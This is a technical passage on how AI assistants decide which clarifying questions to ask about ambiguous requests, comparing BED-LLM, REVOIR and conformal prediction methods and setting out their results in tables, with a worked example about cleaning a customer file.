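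The same happens to the 40% of users who mean C or D (remove personal details). Stopping rules based on entropy or the top weight can't detect the problem, because both measure uncertainty only among the listed intents.

### Reweighting an old list or writing a new one

An assistant that keeps its original list can't find a missing intent by treating answers more cautiously. Suppose it allows for a wrong reply one time in ten, so that no weight falls to zero. The "yes" about rows multiplies the odds of A against B by nine. If the assistant then asks whether the rows are duplicates, the user says "no", which divides the odds by nine. If it asks whether any real customer information should be lost, the user says "yes", which fits neither intent and leaves the odds unchanged. After these three truthful answers, the weights are back at 0.79 and 0.21. Someone who meant C would give those answers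 73% of the time, while their probability under the assistant's list is only 0.9%. The assistant doesn't compare these two probabilities because C isn't on its list.

A stricter assistant, which removes any intent that contradicts an answer, would have none left after the second reply and would have to ask the model for more.

The assistant can also ask for new intents after every answer, without waiting for the list to run out. The overconfident model from earlier produces A, B, C and D with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.10. If it correctly accounts for the "yes" about rows, only A and C remain possible, and the probability of C rises from 0.05 to 0.05/0.65, or about 0.08. Fifteen samples would then include C 70% of the time, up from 54% before the question. If the user also says that the rows aren't duplicates, only C remains of the four intents.

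Strict removal is risky, though, because people make mistakes. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2026), 42 people played a version of Battleship in pairs. One player asked yes-or-no questions about hidden ships, and the other, who could see the whole board, answered correctly 92.5% of the time. If an assistant's users were equally accurate and their mistakes were independent, ten answers would have a 54% chance of including at least one mistake. A strict assistant would then discard the true intent, and would discard it again whenever the model proposed it. Allowing for errors prevents this, but makes it harder to notice when the true intent is missing from the hypotheses.

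### How BED-LLM rebuilds its list

BED-LLM, which Choudhury and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, combines strict removal with new proposals. In guessing games, it works through these steps before each question:

1. It prompts the model for a batch of different candidates in a single reply. The prompt includes the questions and answers so far, newest first, and encourages variety. The temperature is 1.3, which is higher than usual.
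2. It has the same model check every new candidate against every past answer. If the model thinks the actual reply had a probability below 0.2 for that candidate, BED-LLM rejects it.
3. It keeps any candidates from the previous turn that fit the latest answer.
4. If it has fewer than 15 candidates, it goes back to the model for more, up to three rounds in total, with the earlier candidates in the prompt.
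5. It removes duplicates and gives the remaining candidates equal weights.
6. It has the model propose 15 questions, estimates the expected information gain (EIG) of each, and asks the best one.

The check in step 2 is cruder than Bayes' rule because a candidate under which the actual reply had a probability of 0.25 keeps the same weight as one under which it had a probability of 0.99. The check can also make an error permanent. If the model is wrongly confident about how a user with the true intent would answer some question, the true intent will fail the same check each time the model proposes it, so new proposals can't restore it as they can an intent that the model omitted.

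When only one candidate is left, BED-LLM asks about it directly, for example "Is it a wolverine?" If the answer is "no", the search continues. An assistant could do the same by asking "Shall I remove the duplicate rows?" before it changes the file. An assistant that chose questions only by EIG score would never ask this once A has all the weight, but asking gives the user who means C a chance to say "no". Each user whom the assistant had understood correctly would have to answer one extra question.

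### Why BED-LLM doesn't use the model's own weights

In principle, a rational agent should start from its own beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule. Choudhury and colleagues point out that this applies only if the prior represents the agent's beliefs, and they doubt that a language model's probabilities do. The model's samples concentrate on a few hypotheses, as they found when they asked for a famous person 200 times. An accurate Bayesian update would also require a very large number of calls to the model.

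An alternative that takes less compute is to put the conversation in the prompt and rely on the model to take it into account. Choudhury's group found that even GPT-4o often failed at this. It regularly proposed candidates that earlier answers had ruled out, and it became too confident too soon. Both problems grew worse as the conversation got longer, even though the prompt then contained more information about the user.

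After each answer, the group gives the surviving candidates equal weights again, even if some fit much better than others. The group mentions that the candidates could be reweighted, but chose not to rely on the model's probabilities. Equal weights avoid the model's overconfidence, but they aren't an estimate of what people want.

### Results in 20 Questions

The main tests use the game 20 Questions, in which the player tries to identify a target by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. The targets come in three sets of 100: animals, celebrities and miscellaneous things. The player is given only the category, not a list of candidates. A second language model is given the target and answers the questions. A guess must match the target's name exactly, ignoring capitalization, though the researchers accepted some alternative names.

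The group tested six models and seven alternatives to BED-LLM. The table gives the percentage of targets identified by the end of the game. The first three columns of figures are averages over the six models, calculated from the published results, and the last is for Mistral-Large on celebrities.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things | Mistral-Large, celebrities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
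| Model asks without help | 36 | 28 | 27 | 19 |
| Model reasons before each question | 44 | 41 | 34 | 42 |
| Most even split of the list | 75 | 52 | 40 | 63 |
| BED-LLM | 86 | 74 | 52 | 91 |
| BED-LLM, scoring by answer entropy | 76 | 55 | 42 | 68 |
| BED-LLM, model picks the question | 50 | 35 | 30 | 36 |
| BED-LLM, answer first and then hypothesis | 61 | 39 | 28 | 66 |
| BED-LLM, without filtered beliefs | 33 | 29 | 18 | 31 |

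BED-LLM did best with every model on every set. The 2025 preprint listed Mistral-Large's unaided score on celebrities as 14% instead of 19%. With 100 targets per set, a single model's result has a standard error of up to five points, so small differences in the last column mean little. The models also date from about 2024, and newer ones may need less help.

These results are encouraging about coverage. A list of 15 animals can include at most 15 of the 100 targets, so the right animal should have been on the opening list in no more than about 15 games per set, but BED-LLM identified 95 of the 100 animals with both Mistral-Large and Qwen2.5-72B. The model must have added most of the targets later, using the answers. An assistant can therefore recover from a poor first list if it keeps asking and the answers describe the target well enough for the model to generate it.

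User requests differ from the game in two ways. First, the player has up to 20 questions and can tell that it hasn't won yet, whereas an assistant may stop after one or two because it judges that it has understood the request. Second, a model has learned a lot about animals, so clues such as "marsupial" and "nocturnal" soon lead it to the right ones. It may have learned much less about the unusual things a particular company does with its customer file.

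The results in the unfiltered-beliefs row suggest that performance depends heavily on keeping the candidate list consistent with earlier answers. This version still chose questions by EIG, but it calculated EIG over the model's own proposed candidates, including ones that contradicted earlier answers. It did worse than the unaided model in 11 of the 18 combinations of model and target set. A question that divides candidates already ruled out gives the player little information, even if its EIG is calculated precisely.

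The calculation matters too. When the model itself had to choose the most informative question from the same candidates as BED-LLM, it averaged 39% across the three sets, against 71% for BED-LLM.

The results also support the group's preference for starting from the hypothesis. The version that generates a likely answer first never did better than scoring by answer entropy. It also took over 41 hours on the animal set with Qwen2.5-72B, compared with two and a half hours for BED-LLM and 26 minutes for the model on its own.

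None of these tests isolates coverage or the weights. The version without filtered beliefs comes closest, but BED-LLM's beliefs differ from the raw ones in consistency, variety and weighting, so the drop can't be attributed to coverage alone. Adding the true target to every list and changing nothing else would measure the effect of coverage. Keeping the lists and replacing the equal weights with others would measure the effect of the weights.

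This game would be a poor test of weights because each target appears exactly once and the sets mix common and obscure targets, so equal weights are nearly correct. A player that correctly expected people to think of a dog more often than a dhole, a kind of wild dog, would gain nothing. Among users who send the same request, however, some intents are much more common than others, and equal weights don't reflect that.

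*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* instead trains the model to ask informative questions, using EIG as the reward. This more than doubled a seven-billion-parameter model's success rate in 20 Questions. The training aims to build the skill into the model, while BED-LLM works with any existing model but must do its calculations during the conversation.

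### When answer entropy picks the wrong question

Choudhury's group advises against using answer entropy, also called predictive entropy, as a shortcut for expected information gain (EIG). Unlike EIG, answer entropy doesn't subtract the uncertainty about the answer that would remain even if the assistant knew the intent.

The two scores don't always disagree. Grand's group assumes that the player who answers makes a mistake with the same probability $\varepsilon$ on every question. If $p$ is the probability that the correct answer is "yes", and $H_b$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome, then

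$$\mathrm{EIG} = H_b\big(\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p\big) - H_b(\varepsilon)$$

The first term is the answer entropy, and the second is the same for all questions, so both scores rank the questions in the same order. The rankings can differ only if some questions have noisier answers than others. That is likely with open-ended questions, because some are vague, irrelevant, or about something the user doesn't know.

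In 20 Questions, replacing EIG with answer entropy lowered BED-LLM's average success from 71% to 58%. This is the cleanest comparison because the rest of the method stayed the same. There also seems to be little reason to use answer entropy in a system like this, since the program calculates both from the same model calls.

Choosing the most even split, which assumes that each hypothesis determines the answer, averaged 55%. The version with answer entropy did only slightly better, so allowing for uncertain answers hardly helped until the program also subtracted that uncertainty from the score.

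### Film preferences and a different answering model

BED-LLM's second task, inferring a paragraph that describes someone's taste in films, is closer to what an assistant does. Choudhury's group took 200 people's ratings from the MovieLens dataset and had OpenAI's o3 model write such a paragraph from each person's ratings. A language model then played that person and answered five multiple-choice questions. The system considered at least five possible descriptions and eight questions at a time. Unlike in the guessing games, it didn't show the model the hypotheses when asking for questions, because doing so had worked less well when hypotheses were complex and overlapping.

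After each answer, the system recommended ten films, and the model playing the user rated them from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than those of the unaided model, but the difference was smaller than in 20 Questions. Scoring questions by answer entropy did not improve on the unaided model.

A film recommendation can succeed even if no hypothesis matches the person exactly. Someone who loves slow historical dramas may be happy with a list meant for people who like serious films in general. An inexact match is also good enough for many other requests to an assistant, but not for all of them. If a user wants inactive customers deleted, for example, deleting duplicates doesn't help.

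Most of the tests used the same model to ask and to answer, which makes the answers unrealistically easy to predict. When the system predicts how "wolverine" would affect the answer to a question, it runs almost the same calculation that will later produce the answer, so its answer model is nearly right by construction. In other tests, a different model answered. BED-LLM kept its advantage in 20 Questions, and with films its advantage was clearest when the two models came from different families. This is good evidence that the method tolerates some errors in the answer model, though two language models probably resemble each other more than either resembles a typical user.

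### Asking only if the answer would change what the assistant does

BED-LLM asks a fixed number of questions. REVOIR, the system by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, also decides whether to ask at all. It compares the expected result of acting now with the expected result after one more question, minus a penalty for asking and answering. This comparison is based on the value of information, a concept from decision theory.

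For the customer file, suppose the right task is worth 1 and any other task 0. With the users' true shares, removing duplicates without asking first is worth 0.35. If the assistant asks the question about rows, it would choose A after a "yes" and B after a "no", and would be right for 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60 of users. The question therefore adds 0.25, and the assistant should ask it if the burden on the user is less than that. The question about duplicates also adds 0.25, despite its lower EIG. The question about losing real information has a higher EIG than the one about duplicates but adds only 0.20.

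To make this calculation without knowing the shares, REVOIR has a language model propose five intents and score how well each fits the conversation. It uses these scores as weights to pick an intent, simulates the user's reply, updates the weights, and estimates how good the best action would then be. At each turn, it can keep or drop earlier intents and add new ones.

The scores measure how well each intent fits the request, whereas a prior measures how common each intent is among users. Removing duplicates and deleting inactive customers both fit the words "Clean up the customer file", so a model could reasonably give them the same score, even though the first is almost twice as common among the users.

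Calculating the value of information also doesn't prevent false certainty. If the list contained only A and B, the assistant would calculate a 100% chance of being right after the question about rows. It would then assign no value to a second question, although 40% of users would get the wrong result.

Nguyen-Hien's group tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a dataset of 2,000 ambiguous factual questions, each with several conditions that serve as the possible intents. One language model played a user with one of these intents, and another judged the final answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparisons included REIGN, a version that scores questions by EIG instead of the value of information, and a version that keeps asking until its entropy is low enough.

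With GPT-5.4-mini, these two versions came close to REVOIR in correctness but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. All three build their beliefs the same way, so the difference must come from how they choose questions and decide when to stop. The comparison is therefore a good test of the scoring method, but it provides little evidence about whether the five intents included the right one or had sensible weights.

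When GPT-5.4-mini used ordinary reasoning before deciding whether to ask, it asked very few questions, and its answers were less correct than REVOIR's. With reasoning effort set above "low", it asked hardly any. The researchers suspect that the model used the extra effort to write a better answer to its own interpretation of the question. They found similar trends in other reasoning models.

In a second version of the test, the user could correct the assistant after it acted. In this version, REVOIR gave more correct answers than every other method and needed fewer questions and corrections than all but the methods that rarely asked anything. With a small Llama model, it was the only method whose total number of questions and corrections fell when corrections were allowed.

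Corrections are valuable when the assistant has missed an intent, because the user supplies it. A user who says "No, I meant the customers who stopped ordering" has named C directly. Correcting a draft answer may take less effort than going through a list of clarifying questions. But a correction comes too late once a file with no backup has been deleted, so the assistant should show what it intends to delete before it deletes anything.

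### Lists of whole intents or of separate preferences

REVOIR's second test, ADAPT, involves cooking tasks in a simulated household. The user has several hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served before food, and the score is the percentage of these that the assistant satisfies. The best version of REVOIR keeps a separate belief about each part of the intent, which helps with coverage. For example, ten independent yes-or-no preferences can combine in 1,024 ways. Ten weights, one per preference, can represent all of these combinations, while a list of five complete user profiles would almost always omit the real one.

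Nguyen-Hien's group reports that separate beliefs helped substantially, although whole profiles also did well when the prompt contained examples of other users. An assistant could do the same for the customer file, with one weight for "remove duplicates" and another for "fix spelling", which would also cover people who want both. This works only if the model generates each component, so a list that doesn't mention inactive customers would still miss C. Separate weights also ignore any connections between preferences unless the assistant models them.

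The table shows the percentage of preferences satisfied with Llama 3.1 70B. "Seen" users are those whose preferences the developers could use as examples.

| REVOIR's prompt | Seen users | New users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No example users | 51.5 | 49.5 |
| With example users | 58.8 | 56.0 |

A model fine-tuned in earlier work to ask clarifying questions reached 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR with examples. REVOIR without examples roughly matched an assistant that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions. REVOIR was also at a disadvantage because it had to ask all its questions before it began to cook, while the other methods could ask along the way.

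Of these experiments, the one that found a 6.5-point gain for new users comes closest to testing a better prior. Its examples describe other people, so they can only show the model what users in this household setting tend to want. This could improve both which preferences the model generates and how much weight it gives each one, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. The result still suggests that records of earlier users would help an assistant, even without any training.

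### What other systems add

Kobalczyk's group, whose animal game was described earlier, also used an open list and chose questions by how evenly they split it. Choudhury and colleagues report that their version of even splitting, which includes BED-LLM's filter, far outperformed the published results from Kobalczyk's group. The filter may well explain the difference, but the two implementations could differ in other ways too.

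*CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) is designed to look further ahead. It uses a language model to estimate the probability of each answer, then simulates a tree of possible conversations and adds up the expected information along its branches. It can therefore choose a question that isn't the best on its own but prepares for a good second one. In games where the player has to identify something, *CA-BED* improved success rates by an average of 25% over direct prompting and shortened conversations by about 10%. The comparison is between complete methods, so it can't show what better coverage or weights would have contributed.

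Looking ahead by simulating conversations also depends on which hypotheses are on the list. In the customer file example with only A and B, every simulated conversation ends after one question, because one question is enough to separate them. A deeper search would simulate more conversations with users who mean A or B, but none with a user who means C.

Coverage is hardly a problem in the Battleship study, because the hypotheses are arrangements of ships and the rules determine which ones are possible. A program samples boards that fit what the player has seen. It also translates each question into code and runs it on every sampled board, so the predicted answers are usually accurate. With this help, the win rate of Llama-4-Scout, a fairly weak model, rose from 8% to 82% against people and from zero to 67% against GPT-5.

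Before questions were chosen by EIG, 18.5% of Llama-4-Scout's questions provided no information because earlier answers had already settled them. Choosing by EIG practically eliminated such questions. The gain in win rate also reflects better choices of where to shoot and when to stop asking, so it doesn't measure coverage. But it suggests that even a weak model can propose good questions if a program handles the beliefs, though no comparable program can list everything that "Clean up the customer file" could mean.

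### Users who are language models

The tests of BED-LLM and REVOIR use language models to simulate users. This allows thousands of conversations, but the simulated users may omit or underrepresent the same intents as the model that writes the list. Suppose a developer tests the customer-file assistant with model-generated users, only 5% of whom have intent C. The list A, B and D then covers 95% of the simulated users but only 80% of the real ones. If the model never generates C, both the list and the test will omit it, and the measured coverage will be 100%.

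How serious this problem is depends on where the test's intents come from. For BED-LLM, o3 wrote the list of animals, so the test could also leave out animals that language models tend to omit. The celebrities and miscellaneous things came from earlier research. The film descriptions were based on real people's ratings, but o3 chose what the descriptions mentioned, and a model judged the recommendations. A stronger test would withhold some of each person's ratings and use them to check whether that person liked the recommended films. CondAmbigQA takes its intents from the dataset, so the model that proposes intents doesn't also choose which ones the test includes.

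Simulated users also answer more reliably than real ones, because they have a complete description of what they want and read every question carefully. Real users may not know whether they want old customers deleted until someone asks, or may misunderstand the question. Nguyen-Hien's group therefore tried an inattentive simulated user and found that REVOIR was still reasonably robust. They also compared the simulation with human judgements, which agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases and with the automatic score for answer quality in 41 of 57.

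Those checks support how the simulated user responds once it has an intent. They can't show whether the intents in the test are as common among real users as they are in the dataset. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call tests with real users an important next step. To measure false certainty, researchers would have to ask people what they want before they start, record whether that intent is on the list after each answer, and count how often the assistant stops asking questions when the intent isn't on the list.

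## What conformal methods and an "other" option can guarantee

The weights an assistant gives to candidate intents don't show how often its list leaves out what the user wants. A developer can measure this with records of past requests and what their senders turned out to want. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses such records to decide how many candidates to keep so that the list contains the true one for a chosen share of requests, such as 90%. The guarantee holds even if the weights are wrong, although bad weights make the lists longer.

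### Setting the cut-off from 100 past requests

The usual version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Collect $n$ requests with known intents that played no part in training the model. These are the calibration requests.
2. Score how poorly each request's true intent fits, for example as one minus the weight the model gave it.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate the developer will accept and the brackets mean rounding up.
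4. For a new request, keep every candidate whose score is no higher than that.

With 100 calibration requests and a target of 90%, the rank is 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, which rounds up to 91, so the cut-off is the 91st smallest score. If the new request resembles the old ones, the score of its true intent is equally likely to take any of the 101 positions when ranked with theirs. The chance that it falls at or below the cut-off is therefore 91/101, or 90.1%. Using the 90th smallest score would give only 89.1%.

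Suppose the 91st score is 0.92, so the assistant keeps every intent with a weight of at least 0.08. For "Clean up the customer file", the overconfident model's weights for A to D are 0.60, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.10. The assistant keeps A (remove duplicate rows), B (fix spelling and formatting) and D (remove personal details), and drops C (delete inactive customers). It then misses the fifth of users who mean C when they send this request. The guarantee still holds because other requests are easier.

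The 90% is an average over requests and over the sets of calibration requests that the developer might have collected. With any one set of 100, the real coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. Coverage can also be much lower for some groups of users. If privacy officers send a tenth of all requests, the lists could omit the correct intent for every one of those requests and still reach 90% overall. A developer can calibrate separately for such a group, but needs at least nine calibration requests from it, because with fewer the required rank is higher than the number of scores.

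The guarantee also requires the calibration requests and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. Exchangeability fails if the company starts serving a new kind of customer, or if the calibration requests all came from volunteers. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points to extensions that reweight the calibration data when the developer knows how the requests have changed.

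The method suits an assistant partly because it needs little data. It can set a cut-off from 100 different requests, each with one known intent, whereas checking the weights for a single request requires knowing what many people who sent it meant.

### A fixed menu of intents

The method is simplest when the possible intents form a fixed menu, as in a bank's chatbot. *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2024) applies it to classifiers that assign each message to one intent from the menu. If the conformal set contains one intent, the chatbot acts on it. If it contains a few, a language model turns them into a clarifying question. If it contains more than seven, the chatbot asks the user to rephrase or passes the conversation to a person.

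The group tested this on six public English datasets and one Dutch banking dataset, mostly with versions of BERT, a language model from 2018. The table shows five of them. Values are percentages, except in the options column. Coverage excludes requests that the system rejected as too ambiguous.

| Dataset (number of intents) | Target | Coverage | Sets with one intent | Options per question asked | Rejected |
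| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C150 (150) | 99 | 99 | 97 | 2.7 | 0 |
| ACID (175) | 98 | 98 | 87 | 3.0 | 3 |
| B77 (77) | 97 | 98 | 73 | 2.8 | 4 |
| HWU64 (64) | 95 | 95 | 82 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Dutch bank (61) | 90 | 91 | 25 | 3.5 | 11 |

Coverage met the target on all seven datasets. The group chose the targets by trying several on the calibration data, which technically weakens the guarantee, but the test results show no sign of harm.

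The Dutch dataset, which comes from a working business, was by far the hardest for the conformal method. The method rejected 11% of the requests and covered 91% of the rest, or only 81% of all requests. Always showing the five most likely intents covered 91% of all requests. The conformal method's advantage was that it took less effort, since a quarter of the requests needed no question and the questions it did ask were shorter.

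Nothing limits the error rate among single-intent sets, which the chatbot acts on without asking. The group compared coverage across set sizes by looking at the size with the worst coverage, and got mixed results. It suspects that intents with very few examples distort this measure.

A fixed menu can also lack what the user wants. The group added such requests to C150 to test whether rejections would catch them. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 at best, was only 0.07. Tuning the settings on examples of requests outside the menu raised the score to 0.91, but those settings would produce many more questions, and longer ones, in ordinary use. So the size of the set is a poor indicator of a missing intent unless the developers already have examples of what is missing.

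### When the model writes the candidates

In *ConU*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024) extended the method to free-form answers from language models. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and scored each by how common its meaning was and how closely it resembled the other answers. Across seven models and four question datasets, coverage ranged from 90.2% to 100% for a target of 90%, and the prediction sets contained 1.0 to 4.3 answers on average.

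These results assume that at least one of the ten samples is acceptable. Wang's group required this of every calibration question, and argues that if all $N$ calibration questions have an acceptable sample, a new question will lack one with a probability of at most $1/(N+1)$. That follows if the calibration questions happened to turn out that way, but not if the developer threw out the failures, because the remaining questions would be easier than the new ones. In the group's tests, Llama 2 7B reached 100% coverage on medical exam questions that it answered correctly only 38% of the time, so the coverage figures probably include only questions that satisfy the assumption. According to the group, how to check whether the right answer has been sampled is an unsolved problem.

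For user intents, the assumption ignores the most serious failure, which is that the samples don't include the true intent. Suppose this happens for 15 of 100 calibration requests. Keeping every sample would cover only 85% of requests, so no cut-off can reach 90%. The developer can detect this by giving the 15 failures an infinite score. The 91st smallest score, which sets the cut-off, is then infinite, so the list would have to include every possible intent. If the developer drops the 15 failures instead, the cut-off is the 78th smallest of the remaining 85 scores, and it covers 78/86, or 91%, of the requests whose intent the model sampled. That is only 77% of all requests, although the developer believes it is 90%.

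### Sampling until a calibrated rule says stop

In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) calibrate the sampling as well as the selection. Their program draws one response at a time, rejects it if it is too similar to earlier ones or too improbable under the model, and stops once a confidence score for the whole set is high enough. Each of these three decisions has a threshold.

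For each combination of thresholds, the program tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above the limit, and keeps the combination only if it can reject that hypothesis using the calibration data. With 100 calibration requests, an error limit of 10% and a 5% risk of accepting a combination that exceeds it, a single combination passes if it fails on at most four requests. Five failures are too many, because a combination with an error rate of exactly 10% would fail on five or fewer requests 5.8% of the time, which is more than the 5% allowed. With the same number of requests and the same error limit, split conformal prediction leaves nine scores above its cut-off. The test is stricter, but its guarantee is stronger because it holds with 95% confidence for the calibration set that the developer has.

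The group tried this on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, with at most 20 samples per input. The average error rate never exceeded the limit. For trivia, the best scoring rules produced sets that averaged less than half the size of those produced by taking a fixed number of samples.

A stopping rule can only find intents that the model samples. If the model returns an intent with probability $p$, a 90% chance of seeing it takes $\lceil \log 0.1 / \log(1-p) \rceil$ independent samples. That is 11 samples for a probability of 0.20, but 45 for the 0.05 that the overconfident model gives to C. Twenty samples for the customer-file request would cover 90% of all senders on average, but only 64% of those who mean C. When 20 samples are too few for the chosen limit, the method finds no valid thresholds and gives no guarantee rather than a false one.

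The method guarantees at least one "acceptable" response, and the developer defines what is acceptable. If any plausible reading counted, a list with only A would pass for every user, so the developer has to calibrate by checking each list against what that particular user wanted. Quach and colleagues exclude conversations in which later prompts depend on earlier ones, so their guarantee could apply to the opening list but not to a list that the assistant rebuilds after the user answers.

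### Reserving room for everything else

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) add a label called "Everything Else", which stands for all the answers the model hasn't produced. A set that contains this label always counts as correct, so any coverage target can be met. The aim is then to use the label as rarely as possible.

The method estimates the missing mass from the answers seen once, as in the Good-Turing estimate. It also estimates how much one more sample would reduce the missing mass, using the number of answers seen exactly twice, $N_2$. An answer with probability $p$ contributes $p^2(1-p)^t$ to the expected reduction after $t$ samples, and the expected number of answers seen twice is a sum of nearly the same terms multiplied by $t(t-1)/2$. The estimated reduction is therefore

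$$\frac{2N_2}{t^2}$$

If five intents have each appeared twice in 100 samples, another sample should reduce the missing mass by about 0.001. Sampling stops when the expected reduction is too small to justify another sample.

The program then gives each sampled answer a score of one minus its estimated probability, and gives "Everything Else" a score of two minus the missing mass. Sampled answers therefore always enter the set before "Everything Else". The cut-off comes from the calibration data, as before.

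Noorani and colleagues compared their method with Conformal Language Modeling, which they altered so that it could use the "other" label. On GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic problems, with a coverage target of 95%, the label appeared in 16% of the new method's sets and 70% of the older method's. The figures were 7% and 40% on questions about geometric shapes, with a target of 60%, and 25% and 32% on questions about dates, with a target of 70%. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, since the older one wasn't designed to limit its use of the label. On GSM8K, 95% coverage with the label in 16% of sets means that the new method's sets named the right answer at least 79% of the time.

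The tests used questions with one right answer, but the approach suits intents well because it lets an assistant state that its list may be incomplete. It is weak when the model is confidently wrong. If the model keeps returning the same few intents, the Good-Turing estimate is near zero, so "Everything Else" gets a score near two, the worst possible, and the cut-off excludes it first. Calibration keeps average coverage at the target, but the failures will tend to occur on the requests where the model repeated itself most, which are the ones an assistant is most likely to act on without asking.

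### "Something else" as a hypothesis

An assistant that chooses questions by expected information gain (EIG) can include all unlisted intents as one extra hypothesis, "something else", and estimate its weight from past records. If the true intent was missing from the list for 15 of 100 past requests, 0.15 is a sensible starting weight.

This gives the assistant a way to notice that its list is wrong. In the earlier example with only A and B on the list, a user who meant C gave three truthful answers that together had a probability of only 0.9% under each listed intent. Suppose "something else" starts with a weight of 0.10 and predicts "yes" and "no" equally often. The three answers together have a probability of 12.5% under it, so its weight rises to 0.61. If it had started at 0.01, its weight would have risen to only 0.12.

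Scoring questions is harder because EIG needs the probability that a user will say "yes" given each hypothesis, and "something else" doesn't specify what the user wants. Suppose the list contains A and B at their true shares of 0.35 and 0.25, and "something else" has the remaining 0.40, which is actually split equally between C and D. The table gives the scores in bits.

| Question | A and B only | "Something else" answers at random | "Something else" answers as C and D do on average | All four intents listed |
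| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete whole rows? | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Lose real information? | 0 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Remove duplicates? | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

With the random answer model, the question about losing information no longer scores zero, but it still ranks last. With the correct average answers, it ranks first, because every user whose intent is not on the list would say "yes". The assistant could know those averages only if it already knew roughly what the unlisted intents were.

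Even with correct averages, the calculation ranks the questions in the wrong order. It treats all the unlisted intents as one hypothesis, so it gives no value to telling them apart. The question about rows is the best of the three, but it comes last because users who mean C say "yes" and users who mean D say "no". This disagreement would help to separate C from D, but the calculation subtracts it, 0.4 bits, as if it were noise.

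A language model could guess how users whose intent is not on the list would answer, but a model that failed to think of C may guess poorly for users who mean C. Records of how such users answered in the past would be better evidence. Without those records, assuming that these users answer at random is a reasonable default for detecting that the list is missing an intent, but it is less reliable for choosing the next question.

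The entropy can also be misleading. If all the weight moves to "something else", the entropy is zero, even though the assistant has only ruled out its guesses. It must then generate new intents that fit the user's answers or ask what the user wants.

### "None of these" as an answer

Offering "none of these" alongside the listed intents avoids most of the problems with the answer model, because a user whose intent is missing should choose it, whatever that intent is. With A and B listed and a probability of 0.40 reserved for the rest, this question scores 1.56 bits, more than any yes-or-no question can. A text box beside "none of these" could supply the remaining 0.4 bits, which separate C from D.

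The assistant's calculation includes this value only if some weight is reserved for intents other than A and B. If A and B have all the weight, the predicted probability that a user chooses "none of these" is zero, and the option adds nothing to the score. A developer may therefore prefer to include the option every time instead of letting the calculation determine whether it appears.

People may still pick the nearest listed intent, especially if they are in a hurry or read "remove duplicate rows" as removing unwanted customers in general. If a quarter of the users who mean C or D did this, 10% of all users would end up with the wrong intent, down from 40% without the option. A developer would have to measure how often real users do this.

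### Choosing questions by the size of the set

Chan, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models*, use conformal sets to choose the questions themselves. They found that entropy calculated from a language model's probabilities hardly changed as a conversation went on, which makes it a poor guide to what to ask. They replace it with the average size of the conformal set that would remain after the answer. The justification is an upper bound on entropy:

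$$H(Y \mid X) < \lambda_\alpha + (1-\alpha_N)\log \mathbb{E}\,|C(X)|$$

Here $Y$ is the true label, $X$ is what the assistant has learned, $|C(X)|$ is the size of the set, and $\alpha_N = \alpha - 1/(N+1)$ for $N$ calibration cases. The term $\lambda_\alpha$ depends on the error rate $\alpha$, $N$ and the number of possible labels. It is the same for every question, so the question with the smallest average set size has the lowest bound.

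The program first simulates many conversations of each length and calibrates a separate cut-off for each length. During a real conversation, it estimates the average set size for every candidate question, asks the question with the smallest estimate, and repeats. It stops when the estimates for the remaining questions hardly vary.

The bound is loose. With 20 possible labels, 100 calibration cases and an error rate of 10%, it allows 1.04 bits of entropy even if every set contains a single label. It also requires the coverage guarantee to hold for the exact conversation so far, which would take far too much data. Chan and colleagues instead use coverage averaged over simulated conversations of the same length, and leave error control for real conversations to future work. Set size is best treated as a practical score that the theory motivates but does not fully support.

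The group tested it with Llama 3.1 8B on a 20-animal version of 20 Questions and averaged the results over five runs. Uncertainty of Thoughts is an earlier method that plans several questions ahead and allows only yes-or-no answers.

| Method | Answers | Questions asked | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | yes or no | 13.6 | 57% |
| Entropy | yes or no | 11.4 | 31% |
| Set size | yes or no | 11.9 | 37% |
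| Entropy | free text | 10.0 | 65% |
| Set size | free text | 10.6 | 83% |

Set size outperformed entropy with both free-text and yes-or-no answers, by a clear margin with free text, and needed about the same number of questions. The group also reports an improvement of nearly 45% over Uncertainty of Thoughts, but its own method used free-text answers while Uncertainty of Thoughts used yes-or-no answers, which carry less information. When both methods used yes-or-no answers, Uncertainty of Thoughts, which plans ahead, did much better.

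The second test used medical exam questions with four possible answers, with one model playing the doctor and another the patient. Choosing by set size was more accurate than choosing by entropy at every step in internal medicine and paediatrics, and about as accurate in neurology. Coverage fell short in neurology, probably because there were only 36 calibration cases. Coverage also fell short of some targets in the animal game.

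The right answer was always among the 20 animals or the four options, so these experiments don't test lists written by a model, which may omit it. But they suggest that when a model's probabilities are unreliable, counting the remaining candidates can be a better guide than entropy. For the customer file with all four intents listed, the questions about rows and about losing information each leave two candidates, while the one about duplicates leaves an average of 2.3, so the count favours the two questions with the highest true EIG.

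### What higher coverage costs

Raising the coverage target makes lists longer, often in jumps. With the overconfident weights, the customer-file candidates enter the list in the order A, B, D, C, and coverage rises from 35% to 60%, 80% and 100%. A developer who wants 90% coverage for this request has to show all four candidates.
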